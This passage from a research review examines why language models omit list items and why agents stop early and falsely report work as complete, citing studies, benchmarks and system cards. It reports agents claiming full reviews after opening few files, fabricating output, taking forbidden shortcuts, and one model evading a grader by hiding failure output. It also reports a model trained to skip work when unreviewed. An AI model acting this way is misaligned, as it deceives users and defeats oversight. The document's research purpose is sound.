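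After learning from examples, language models usually learn from comparisons. People, or a reward model that predicts their ratings, pick the better of two answers, and training makes answers like it more probable. If longer answers tend to be preferred, the language model learns to write more.

Ma and Liu cite work showing that some reward models gave detailed answers higher scores, so the models trained with them rambled. Developers then penalised length, and Ma and Liu suspect that the penalties were too strong. They did not test this hypothesis, and their results cannot settle it because they did not compare a model before and after such a penalty.

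Neither pressure is about completeness. A grader who likes long answers may reward a list of 16 refund requests with a paragraph on each as much as a plain list of all 40. The effect of a penalty also depends on what the grader checks. In its simplest form, the model receives

reward = quality score − β × number of tokens

where β sets the price of a token. Suppose that β is 0.0001 and that copying one refund request takes 40 tokens, so that each one costs 0.004. If the quality score is recall, each request adds 1/40, or 0.025, and it pays to list them all. If the grader doesn't notice what is missing, a list of 16 requests gets the same quality score as a list of 40, and its total reward is 0.096 higher. The same penalty can therefore be harmless or teach a model to cut lists short. The second case is a real risk, since reviewers of finished answers often miss omissions.

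Preference training can also make answers longer when the comparison accounts for the requested length. Bai and colleagues had their LongWriter model write four answers to each of about 4,000 requests, scored the answers for quality and length, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to one of the other three. On requests for 4,000 words or more, the model's length score rose from 80.3 to 90.3.

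Developers have a further reason to penalise length in reasoning models, because much of the reasoning is redundant. Jayabahu and Adeleke studied a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. It typically reached high confidence in its answer to a maths problem after about 1,650 tokens but went on to about 3,700. When it continued, it lost a correct answer more often than it gained one.

In their experiments, a penalty mainly shortened the longest reasoning and did not teach the model where to stop on each problem. Checking 100 messages one at a time takes long reasoning even if none of it is redundant, so a penalty like this might remove some of the checks. This is an inference, because the experiments used maths problems and did not include lists.

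Companies also write down how long answers should be. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. When OpenAI first presented it, in *Introducing the Model Spec*, the default behaviours included "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". Ma and Liu say that OpenAI's guidelines encourage models to be succinct, but this default encourages thoroughness too.

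The line gives no rule for when the two conflict, as they do when a user wants all 40 refund requests. It also describes a goal, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes clear that the company does not claim its models already meet that goal. Written guidance therefore can't show whether training has made a model cut lists short.

### Reading the length before the answer begins

If a model plans a short answer before it starts to write, its internal values might reflect that plan. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for such a plan using probes, small networks trained to read one piece of information from another model's internal values. They trained the probes to predict the number of tokens in the answer using only the values at the end of the prompt.

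In four post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the predictions correlated strongly with the real lengths. The correlation was weaker in the base versions of the same models, which suggests that post-training strengthens this information. Dong and colleagues also prompted the models to estimate the length of their answers before writing them, and these estimates were much worse than the predictions. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and those of most post-trained models were only slightly better. The comparison puts the estimates at a slight disadvantage, because the models gave them in a separate run with a different prompt.

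Models also misjudge the length of text they have already written. In the LIFEBENCH tests, the researchers asked models to give a word count at the end of each answer. GLM-4-9B reported the requested word count even when its answer had a very different length.

*How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information simpler, linear probes add. For Llama-3.1-8B's answers to school maths problems, always guessing the median length gave an average error of 59 tokens, while the probe's error was 42. A statistical model given only the prompt's length and words had an error of 50.5, about half the probe's improvement over the median guess. Part of what a probe detects may therefore be simple features of the question, such as its length.

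The estimate also changes as the model writes. In most tests, a probe that read the current internal values was more accurate than one that made a single prediction at the start and counted down. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", usually a sign that it was about to revise its reasoning, the estimate of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average. The internal values seem to contain a forecast that is updated during writing more than a fixed plan, although the probe may partly have been reacting to the word "Wait" itself.

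Even when a probe can predict an answer's length from a model's internal state, that length may not come from the model's learned habits. A prompt that asks for three cities, for example, makes a short answer predictable whatever those habits are. The information the probe detects may also have no influence on the answer, a question Dong and colleagues leave open. Even if it does, the reason for a short answer remains unclear. If a probe correctly predicts that a model will list 16 refund requests when there are 40, its prediction would be the same whether the model had learned to keep lists short or had recognised only 16 of the messages as refund requests while reading them.

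### Training models to judge their own length

Several of the LIFEBENCH researchers later tried to close the gap between what a model's internal values contain and what it does. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks at once. In the first, the model answered a request for a certain number of words, c, and received a reward that depended on the actual number, L:

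reward = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c)

An answer with half or one and a half times the requested number of words scores 0.5. In the second task, the model read its own answers and learned to state their word counts. This counting task had more weight early in training, and its weight then fell gradually to zero.

The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores on the LIFEBENCH tests, limited to requests below 4,000 words.

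| Training | Length score |
|---|---|
| None | 53.8 |
| Example answers only | 30.1 |
| Reward for length only | 70.9 |
| Reward and counting together | 80.6 |

Training on counting alone made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-3B's score went from 46.0 to 46.8, and Llama-3.2-3B's from 40.9 to 40.7. Learning to count the length of a finished text is evidently not enough to control the length of the next one. But models that had first learned to count gained about four points more from the same reward than models that had not. Probes also predicted answer length better after the combined training.

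The drop from 53.8 to 30.1 shows that example answers can also do harm. The researchers suggest that long examples dominated the training, and that examples show the model what to do but not what to avoid.

These results suggest that much of the trouble with length came from a skill that ordinary training had left undeveloped, not from a fixed limit or a preference for short answers. They provide little evidence about completeness, because the reward counts words. A model can get the full reward for a list that leaves out half the items and describes the rest at twice the length. To teach a model to finish lists, the reward would have to count correct items.

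### Changing the length from inside

Researchers can test whether an internal signal influences length by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's internal values while it writes. Merzouk and colleagues did this with the direction their probe had found in Llama-3.1-8B. On the maths problems, the average answer was 227 tokens long without steering and between 155 and 283 with it, depending on how strongly they steered and which way. The signal the probe reads, or something closely tied to it, therefore affects when the model stops. They did not measure whether the answers were still correct, so the longer ones may contain more reasoning or just more words.

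Jayabahu and Adeleke found a direction in a model's internal values that affects when it stops reasoning. They calculated it by subtracting the average values before the model became confident of the right answer from the average values afterward. Adding this direction shortened the reasoning, and subtracting it strongly could keep the model from ever finishing. Adding a direction from a different task at the same strength did not change the length, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the model.

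At the layer that gave the best control, a modest push toward stopping sooner shortened the reasoning by 31% but lowered accuracy from 72% to about 56%, because the model often stopped before it had worked out the answer. Training the model instead to stop only once it had enough reasoning to answer correctly shortened the reasoning by about 24% on new problems and left accuracy roughly the same.

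These experiments show that researchers can change when a model stops without changing the request. Neither team worked with lists, so the experiments do not show that models normally stop before they have to. In the closest result, Gandikota and colleagues altered certain heads in an image model and made it continue a finished list or end an unfinished one. They did not test this on a list that the model had cut short on its own.

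## Agents that stop early and report the work as done

In July 2026, Fortune published a story from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026). A user had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to go through each of 80 files, flag the problems and fix what it could. The agent reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but the user found that it had opened only 11. The account is second-hand and omits the user's name, the model version and the exact instructions, so outsiders cannot check it. Controlled tests have since found similar behaviour in many models.

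### A separate action for every file

In the refund task, all 100 messages are already in the prompt. An agent with 80 files may start with little more than their names and have to call a tool to read each one, so it can leave out a file it has never read.

Omissions are easier to trace when an agent works through tool calls, because the log shows which files it opened even if its final report is wrong. When a model only writes out a list, the output doesn't show whether it rejected a missing item or overlooked it.

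Logs can also be misleading. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, notes that an agent may call tools or edit files outside the recorded chat, and that some sessions end before the agent has time to finish. An agent can also search dozens of files with one command and see a few lines of each. If that happened in Russell's case, the agent saw parts of more than 11 files.

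Besides choosing what to open, the agent usually decides when the job is over. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys 17 agent frameworks, the programs that run a model in a loop of tool calls. OpenAI's Agents SDK treats a reply as final if it is text of the expected type with no tool call, so a model ends the job if it writes a progress note after file 11 without calling another tool, even if it writes in the note that the work is unfinished. Other frameworks run until the model makes a special "finish" call, and some also limit the number of steps.

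### Reviews that leave files unread

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes OverclaimBench, the closest controlled match to Russell's story. The researchers gave agents five review jobs, such as auditing the code of a billing service or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. The files for each job fitted within every model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in. A file counted as touched if the agent saw at least one line that appeared in no other file.

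Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Another model compared each final report with the log. The agent explicitly claimed the review was complete in 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and disclosed it in 19.6%. The table shows results for six of the 12 models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Touched every file | Disclosed the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
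|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

An agent that missed one file counts the same here as one that missed nearly all of them. But agents that had read less than a tenth of the material falsely claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read almost everything.

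Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each job, such as an error that an agent could find only by combining lines from several files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the lines needed to find them, and 1.8% when they had not. By these figures, about four in five of the missed defects involved lines the agent had not read. For the rest, the agent had read the necessary lines but did not report the defect.

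Most models touched every file in some of their runs, which suggests that they could do the work under the same procedure. But results varied strongly between the five jobs, so a model may have finished only the easier ones. Smyth and colleagues also made the collections large and complicated because agents did not reliably fail on simpler ones. The failure rates therefore apply to demanding reviews and would probably be lower in everyday work.

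A further 1,200 runs either required or prohibited subagents, which are additional copies of a model that each take on part of a job. Requiring them led to more complete reviews for most models. But when a review was still incomplete, the final report did not disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A main agent that relies on its subagents' summaries can pass on a false claim even if it skipped nothing itself.

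### Stopping with most of the budget left

An agent might stop because it has run out of permitted tool calls. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,050 business tasks in areas such as finance, logistics and documentation. A program first completed each task, and the agents could then make more tool calls than the program had used. Task size, measured by the amount of text in the program's tool calls and their results, ranged from about 64,000 to a million tokens.

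The five models reached 90.4% of the intermediate goals on the smallest tasks and 46.8% on the largest. Liu and colleagues also looked at failed runs in which the agent had submitted a final answer. In 2.4% of these runs on the smallest tasks, the agent answered after reaching less than a quarter of the goals, with more than half of its tool calls left. The share was 15.3% on tasks of 256,000 tokens and 54.0% on the largest tasks.

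A shortage of tool calls therefore cannot explain most of the failed answers on the largest tasks. The agents may still have been stuck, because later steps depended on earlier results. After a failed step, they recovered within seven more attempts 87.9% of the time on the smallest tasks and 73.0% on the largest. They also had to work from summaries of their earlier actions once their input reached 200,000 tokens. The models differed widely on the largest tasks, where Grok 4.6 reached 73.4% of the goals and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 21.3%.

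*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measures how often agents falsely report success. It uses AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where a program can check whether the agent changed the data as requested. Among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success. False claims were more common on easier tasks, because agents declared success after very little exploration. A lack of ability does not easily explain this pattern, although agents may fail more openly on harder tasks.

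*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies the inaccurate claims in coding agents' reports. Of these claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated the agent's success. In the largest subgroup, with 110 claims, the agent presented unfinished work as complete.

### System cards on early stopping and diligence

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, reports the company's own tests of the model and includes feedback from people who used it before its release. One theme was "excessive hesitation and early stopping". The model often paused to ask unnecessary questions. Oddly, it also repeatedly told users to go to bed. Anthropic gives no rate for this and notes that none of the feedback was entirely new. Stopping to ask a question is a milder problem than falsely reporting that all 80 files are done, because the user can see that the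 work is unfinished.

Anthropic also argues that some failures that once reflected a lack of capability are now better seen as failures of alignment, in which the model does not do what its developers and users intend. An early model that failed to mention an important fact had probably not noticed it. Newer models increasingly notice such facts but keep to their immediate task and leave them out. In one of Anthropic's tests, the main failure was that models recognised a questionable calculation and reported its result anyway. The argument extends to agents. If the record of 11 opened files is still in an agent's context, the agent has enough information to report that 69 remain.

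Four tests in the card measure this kind of diligence.

| What the model had to do | Claude Opus 4.8 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Notice flawed data before reporting a result | No false numbers reported | First Claude model with a perfect score |
| Summarise a coding session that had partly failed | Left out important problems in 3.7% of cases | Claude Mythos Preview: 27.6% |
| Trace a value through misleading code | No wrong answers | Claude Opus 4.7: 25% wrong |
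| Avoid guessing a command for an unfamiliar tool | Nearly perfect | More than ten times better than Claude Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic calls these "toy" evaluations. They are short, but models are most likely to show these failures in long contexts. In the summary test, the model described a session that Anthropic had supplied rather than its own work. None of the four evaluations involves a long list of items, so the scores are weak evidence about whether Opus 4.8 would open all 80 files.

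There is very little published evidence that the model knew it was taking a shortcut. Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Its review mentions a pattern of stopping early and presenting this as a principled limitation, "with reported interpretability evidence suggesting awareness of the shortcut", and recommends that the card connect the user feedback to this evidence more clearly. Anthropic considered the review broadly reasonable, but the card's section on model internals does not describe the evidence.

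That section covers other cases of what Anthropic calls knowing dishonesty. In one, the model described an image that was not there while an internal signal for a missing attachment was active. Anthropic also found signs that the model was thinking about a grader, without being prompted to and without saying so, in around 5% of sampled training episodes, though it does not trust the exact figure. These findings make it plausible that a model could knowingly stop early, but the only direct evidence is one clause from a review by another model, with no method, number or example.

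In one incident, Opus 4.8 worked around a check against stopping early. Anthropic had a second model read the end of the agent's record and send the agent back to work if tests were failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind this check and decided that the verdict was wrong. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and produced enough clean output to push earlier failures out of the part the second model could see. Anthropic lists this among very rare attempts to bypass a grader.

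Later system cards show improvement on some measures, but the problem remains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, does not list early stopping among the themes of user feedback, but it reports that the model more often made up information during training when a task did not supply enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, lists outside users' complaints that the model did less than they asked. It also describes training episodes in which the model fabricated output for work it had not done.

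In Anthropic's automated audit, Opus 5 was much better than earlier models at disclosing bad or lazy behaviour. It also got a perfect score on a new test of lazy investigation. The correct response in that test is always to take no action, so a hesitant model can do well without being thorough. On longer jobs, Smyth and colleagues found that Opus 5 disclosed its gaps more often than any other model they tested, but still falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of 100 runs.

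OpenAI has reported similar problems. Nolan notes that in 2025 it acknowledged that its Codex agent sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks. Smyth and colleagues cite its system card for GPT-5.6, which lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work. They add that OpenAI had earlier blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and had then trained models on impossible tasks with a reward for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, so honesty learned on impossible tasks may not carry over to tasks that are possible but tedious.

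### What changed in Claude Code in spring 2026

A product's settings can also make the same model less thorough. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions. Laurenzo concluded that the tool had become "lazy", citing reasoning that stopped early and a tendency to take the easiest or fastest action instead of the best one.

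Later that month, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic attributed the decline to three product changes. None altered the models' weights, the numbers they learn in training, so the changes form a kind of natural experiment.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
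| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The effort setting controls how long the model thinks before it answers or acts. Anthropic lowered the default because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. Anthropic's own tests showed only slightly worse results at medium effort, but users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change.

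The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in the final response, unless the task required more detail. Weeks of testing before the release had shown no harm. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the instructions one at a time, one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The brevity instruction is better evidence than the lower effort setting of a learned policy, in this case one set by instructions. A few words about length made the same model do worse, though they may also have left it less room to work things out in writing, which would mean the procedure changed too. Lowering the effort reduces the model's reasoning budget, so worse results at lower effort are compatible with a capability limit.

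None of this evidence measures omissions. Anthropic's test measured coding quality, and a 3% drop does not show how many files or steps the model skipped. User reports are harder to interpret because the bug and the lower effort setting overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. While the bug was active, the model lost its record of why it had made earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The brevity instruction cannot explain the first complaints, because Anthropic was already investigating reports in early March, six weeks before it added the instruction.

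### Rewards for looking finished

Training could teach a model to stop early and claim success if graders see only its final report. An agent that opens 11 files and one that opens all 80 can submit equally convincing reports, but the second does far more work. Length penalties would add to the pressure to stop early. AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that companies train models to avoid using too much computation "for obvious economic reasons".

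Very light checking would remove the incentive in the 80-file case. Suppose a grader compares the report with the log for two files chosen at random. If the agent opened 11 of the 80, the chance that it opened both is 11/80 × 10/79, or under 2%, so the grader would almost always catch it. If it opened 75, the grader would catch it only about 12% of the time. A habit of skipping most of the files should therefore survive only where graders don't check the work at all, while a habit of skipping a few could survive some checking.

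Smyth and colleagues propose two ways this habit could arise, but they tested neither. Graders may have given high marks to convincing reports of unfinished work, so the model learned to produce them. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always finished them, and it was never rewarded differently for finishing than for claiming to finish. In that case, false reports would appear only on longer jobs, and the habit could have formed without any false report being rewarded.

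Greenblatt (2026), in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, describes long autonomous jobs, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with loose instructions, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts undone and reported that it had finished. In one project to reproduce a research paper, it skipped substantial parts despite instructions to be thorough. It tended to skip parts that were harder or where a failure would have been obvious. Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded this.

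When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had followed the full instructions, it usually answered immediately that it had not. The information was evidently available, though the model may not have used it when writing the report. Greenblatt is unsure how much of the behaviour comes from poor alignment and how much from limited capability. Greenblatt also used the models on harder and less closely supervised work than most people do.

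*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) provides the strongest experimental sign of a policy, using older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Shin told the models to open each file individually, without scripts or other agents. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten trials, then batch-processed the files every time. Under the standard instructions, none of the six models followed the method in any trial. When Shin removed the tools that let a model delegate the work, compliance rose to about 75%.

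Removing a tool cannot give a model a new ability, so the models could have opened the files one at a time from the start. This shows that they took a forbidden shortcut but does not show that they skipped items, because a batch can still cover every file. They also complied in 97% of trials when the task was to keep an audit trail.

### Lost context, poor tracking and unclear instructions

Some agents may stop early because they have lost part of their history. When a long job approaches the limit of the context window, many frameworks replace the earlier text with a summary, a step called compaction. If an agent has opened only 11 of the files but its work is summarized as "reviewed the files", it may repeat that claim at the end, with no remaining record of how many it opened.

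Greenblatt saw Opus 4.5 finish just before running out of context, possibly out of a habit of ending the job before compaction. Opus 4.6 tended to finish at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, well short of its one-million-token limit. In the OverclaimBench jobs, the files alone did not fill the context window, so lost context is a weaker explanation there.

An agent that tracks its work poorly can look dishonest, because it does part of a job and reports the whole job as done. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work to the wrong place and reported "Done". The user's request for changes remained out of date. Another agent was supposed to replace text boxes with drop-down menus. It changed one form and reported that all the changes were in place, but other controls on the same page still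 used text boxes.

A request to review a collection of code can also be unclear about whether the agent must read every file. An experienced reviewer might search for the risky parts instead. OverclaimBench counts a review as incomplete if the agent skipped a file because of its name, even if that decision was sensible. In Russell's account, the user explicitly asked the agent to go through each file, so unclear instructions don't explain that case well.

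These explanations account better for why an agent leaves work unfinished than for why it reports the work as done. An agent that has lost its place could report what it remembers and say it is unsure about the rest. A false claim of completeness needs a further cause, such as rewards for confident reports or a habit of writing the summary that usually ends a job.

### Requiring evidence before an agent may stop

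If an agent decides to stop too early, a separate program can take over part of that decision. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tests a system that lets an agent end a job only if recorded evidence supports its claim to have finished. The agents worked with simulated tools on 24 tasks, and some runs started with part of the work missing. With the evidence requirement, none of 66 such runs ended too early, compared with 40 of 66 under an ordinary controller.

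Agents that were prevented from stopping early did not always finish the job. On three kinds of fault that the researchers kept separate, the evidence requirement prevented all six of the early stops that occurred under the ordinary controller, but the number of properly completed runs rose only from 30 to 31 out of 36. The agents were allowed only three more tool calls, which may have been too few for some to finish.

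For a job like Russell's, the program could compare the list of 80 files with the log and reject the final report until the agent has opened every one. That would rule out unopened files but not careless reading. In 17.8% of the OverclaimBench runs in which agents touched every file, they still read less than half of the lines.

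## Tests that separate a capability limit from a learned policy

To find out why a model omits items, a tester can change only one thing about the task and see whether the missing items appear. But a capability limit and a learned policy often lead to the same result. A program that keeps an agent working until it has opened every file doesn't show why the agent would have stopped early.

### What each explanation predicts

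The table assumes the learned policy is to keep answers short. A policy of checking items less carefully would cause omissions throughout the list, which would be harder to distinguish from a capability limit.

| Change | Capability limit predicts | Learned policy predicts | Result that can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| More items, same input length | A growing share of misses, while the answer keeps getting longer | The number of listed items levels off | A cap on output length also makes the number level off |
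| New item order | Misses follow hard or similar items, or stay in weak positions | Misses stay at the end, whichever items are there | A model that cannot write long lists also misses the end |
| Request for completeness, or higher stakes | Little change | Fewer misses | The model may reason for longer, which changes the budget |
| Higher effort setting | Fewer misses if the model lacked room to reason | Fewer misses | Any improvement fits both |
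| Required slot for every item | Slots contain errors | Slots are full and correct | Slots also help a model keep its place |
| Blocked stop token | Repeated or invented items | The missing items, correctly listed | Forcing a model to continue can itself cause errors |
| Shorter lists in separate calls | Fewer misses | Fewer misses | Any improvement fits both |
| Repeated attempts | Hard items are missing each time, others come and go | The answer stops at a similar length each time | Consistent answers may be consistently incomplete |
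| Light fine-tuning on complete lists | Slow improvement | Fast improvement that carries over to new lists | The model may only learn to write longer lists |

Raising reasoning effort or splitting the list often helps, but it is a poor test of why the model skipped items. Reasoning closed the gap between how well GPT-5.1 listed words and how well it judged them, and splitting the work into separate calls solved the million-move Tower of Hanoi, but neither result shows why the model had failed before.

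### Number of items, input length and order

Longer lists usually make the input longer too. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, separated item count from input length with simple tasks such as counting the positive reviews in a collection. They used only items that every model had judged correctly when given each one alone. All 16 models got worse as the number of items rose from 2 to 2,000, and at 2,000 none gave the right total in more than 20% of runs.

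The researchers then added irrelevant sentences to every item, which raised its average length from 136 to 326 tokens. Success rates barely changed when the number of items stayed the same. Across all the runs, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with input length, and the second correlation almost disappeared among runs with the same number of items. The padding repeated a few sentences about grass and sky, which models may have found unusually easy to ignore, but the number of items still clearly mattered more than the amount of text.

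A preference for short answers doesn't explain the decline well, because the models only had to give a total, which hardly got longer. They may have reasoned too little or been unable to keep track of so many judgements, and the results don't show which.

In another version, the models had to write a verdict for each item before the total. In 171 of 4,620 runs, a model gave verdicts for only the first few items, almost always when the list had 500 or more. Only 27 of those answers suggested working in batches. This looks like the cut-off answer, but some of these models may have had too little room, because the output cap of 20,000 tokens left ten tokens per item for a list of 2,000.

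Reordering the same items had little effect on success. A wrong total does not show which items the model got wrong, so we cannot tell whether the errors stayed in the same positions or followed the items. Finding out would require a score for every item.

In the refund task, a cleaner test would keep 100 messages of the same length and vary the number of refund requests from 10 to 80. The model would check the same number of messages each time, but the correct answer would get longer. If it lists every request when there are 10 or 15, but never more than about 16 when there are 40 or 80, it has trouble writing the list or continuing it, not reading the messages.

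### Changing only the request

If new wording alone improves an answer, that suggests a learned policy, but other changes can easily confound the test, as they did in Ma and Liu's experiment. They asked GPT-4o to explain five topics in quantum mechanics, and it covered three of them in 313 words. When they added an instruction to be as detailed, exhaustive and lengthy as possible, it wrote 552 words. The randomness also changed, as mentioned earlier. The instruction asked for length as well as completeness, so the longer answer might have covered the same three topics in more detail.

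A better instruction would be "Include every refund request, and use as few words as you like for each." The tester would count items instead of words and record how many reasoning tokens the model used. If the model finds more requests with the same amount of reasoning, the omissions were at least partly due to a learned policy. A lack of improvement would be weaker evidence of a capability limit, since training may have made the habit too strong for one sentence to override.

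Effort settings are harder to interpret because they change the budget. The lower default effort in Claude Code in spring 2026 could have made the model reach a capability limit sooner or encouraged a habit of doing less. A reasoning model and an ordinary one differ in even more ways. In runs by Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, Qwen3-Thinking gave the right total 69.4% of the time and Qwen3-Instruct 37.9%, averaged over all list lengths, but the two models also had different post-training.

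A required slot, such as a numbered line for each message, works like the checkboxes described earlier, which reduced errors but did not eliminate them. A wrong answer in a slot is consistent with a capability limit, but a model can also fill slots with quick guesses instead of checking each message. The test should therefore include some messages that a quick guess would get wrong, such as one from a customer who mentions a refund but doesn't want one.

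Repeating a request shows how much a model's answers vary, but consistent answers can still be incomplete. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models five times for a text with 100 sections. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote exactly two sections every time, in about 176 words, which made it one of the most consistent models and one of the least complete. The model could write far more than 176 words, so it probably stopped because it habitually gives a sample when asked for a very long text, not because it was unable to write a third section.

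### Preventing the model from stopping

A tester running an open model can block the stop token by setting its probability to zero. The tester should restore it once the list reaches its known length, because a model that has finished but cannot stop has to write something wrong.

He and colleagues changed the scores of certain tokens as the model wrote and blocked the stop token until every required section existed. This made an open model's average output 148% longer and reduced the variation in length by 69%. They report that quality stayed high, which suggests that the model could have written more than it normally did. But the required sections also gave it a structure to follow, so the result does not show how much blocking the stop token achieved alone.

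Bad text after a blocked stop token doesn't by itself show a capability limit. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) forced ten open models to continue stories to 16,000 tokens. Another model scored the quality of each part out of 10, and the average fell from about 5 at the start to 2.5 at the end. On separate long writing tasks, nine models could stop naturally. At ordinary sampling settings, 90 to 93% of their texts avoided endless repetition and scored at least 6 for coherence in every part the judge read. Forcing models past their natural stopping points may therefore have caused some of the decline, although the tasks, models and scoring also differed.

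The same study shows why a tester should not change the sampling settings between conditions. On tasks with long structured outputs, such as turning a web page into a table, two strict sampling rules scored about 30% at both temperature 1 and temperature 1.5. At 1.5, the common top-p rule scored only 13% because it let in many unlikely tokens. A tester who raised the temperature while asking for a complete list could easily mistake the resulting errors for a capability limit.

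### Twelve missing items at the end of a list

Suppose a model has to translate a list of 100 short entries. It translates the first 88 correctly, then stops. The number of ways to choose 12 entries from 100 is

100! / (12! × 88!) ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁵

The misses are not uniformly random. If every set of 12 misses were equally likely, the chance of missing exactly the last 12 entries would be about 1 in 10¹⁵. The chance of missing any unbroken run of 12 would still be about 1 in 12 trillion, because there are only 89 such runs.

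This calculation leaves most other explanations open. A model with a small random chance of stopping after each entry would also miss a run at the end, since stopping once causes all 12 misses. Repeating the request would reveal this, because the model would stop at a different place each time. The answer may also have reached its maximum length, which most APIs report.

If the model stops after 88 entries every time, well below the maximum length, it may have a habit of keeping answers short. It may also have failed to generalize to longer lists: if it never saw a list of more than about 88 entries in training, it may not be able to write entry 89 in the same answer. A second test is to start the same model at entry 89.

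| What the model receives | What it shows if it completes the list |
|---|---|
| Only entries 89 to 100 | It can translate these entries |
| All 100 entries, with an instruction to start at 89 | It can also find entries late in a long input |
| All 100 entries and its own first 88 translations, with a request to continue | It can also continue after a long answer |

A model that passes all three versions was able to finish the list but stopped early. If it repeats or invents entries only when its first 88 translations are present, it probably has a limited ability to produce long answers. The easier versions alone would not reveal this limit, because in them the model writes just 12 entries, starting from an empty answer.

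Passing the hardest version doesn't show why the model stopped. It may have learned a general tendency toward short answers, or it may have learned from short examples to end lists at around 88 entries. Telling the model that every entry matters and length doesn't is more likely to change a general tendency than a fixed length. If the model also stops at 88 entries when the list has 150, it seems to have a fixed maximum. Replacing the entries with much shorter ones would then show whether the maximum applies to entries or to tokens.

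Learning when to stop can also damage a model's ability to continue. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment by Newman and colleagues on small models trained to write correctly nested brackets. A model trained without a stop token could handle sequences up to ten times longer than those in its training. The proposed explanation is that predicting the stop token leads a model to track length implicitly and stay within the lengths it has seen. A model that fails at entry 89 may therefore have a real limit that came from learning when to stop. Blocking the stop token would not help in that case, because training has already shaped how the model handles later positions.

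### Models trained to stop early

These tests would be easier to judge on a model whose omissions have a known cause. Kane and colleagues created such a model in November 2026 by training Qwen3-8B to leave short lists unfinished. They made this behavior depend on a single detail of the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's request.

For each task, they wrote two versions of this prompt that differed only in whether someone would review the answer. The example answer completed every item if the prompt described a review, but stopped partway through the list if the prompt stated that answers went straight to the user. The researchers also included complete answers to requests with no system prompt or an ordinary one, so that the model would seem diligent in most tests.

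A control model was trained on the same user requests and prompts about unreviewed answers, but its examples were always complete. Any difference between the two models should therefore come from the unfinished examples, not from the tasks or the mention of oversight.

Kane and colleagues first tried ten ways to make the models reveal the habit, with 100 answers to each. Five supplied the start of the model's answer, such as an opening that began to explain why it cut lists short. The other five asked it to continue a text by an outside observer, such as a bug report about unfinished lists. The model with the habit and the control revealed it at indistinguishable rates. This is a warning against asking a model whether it skips items, but giving both models list tasks and varying the statement about oversight should still have revealed the difference.

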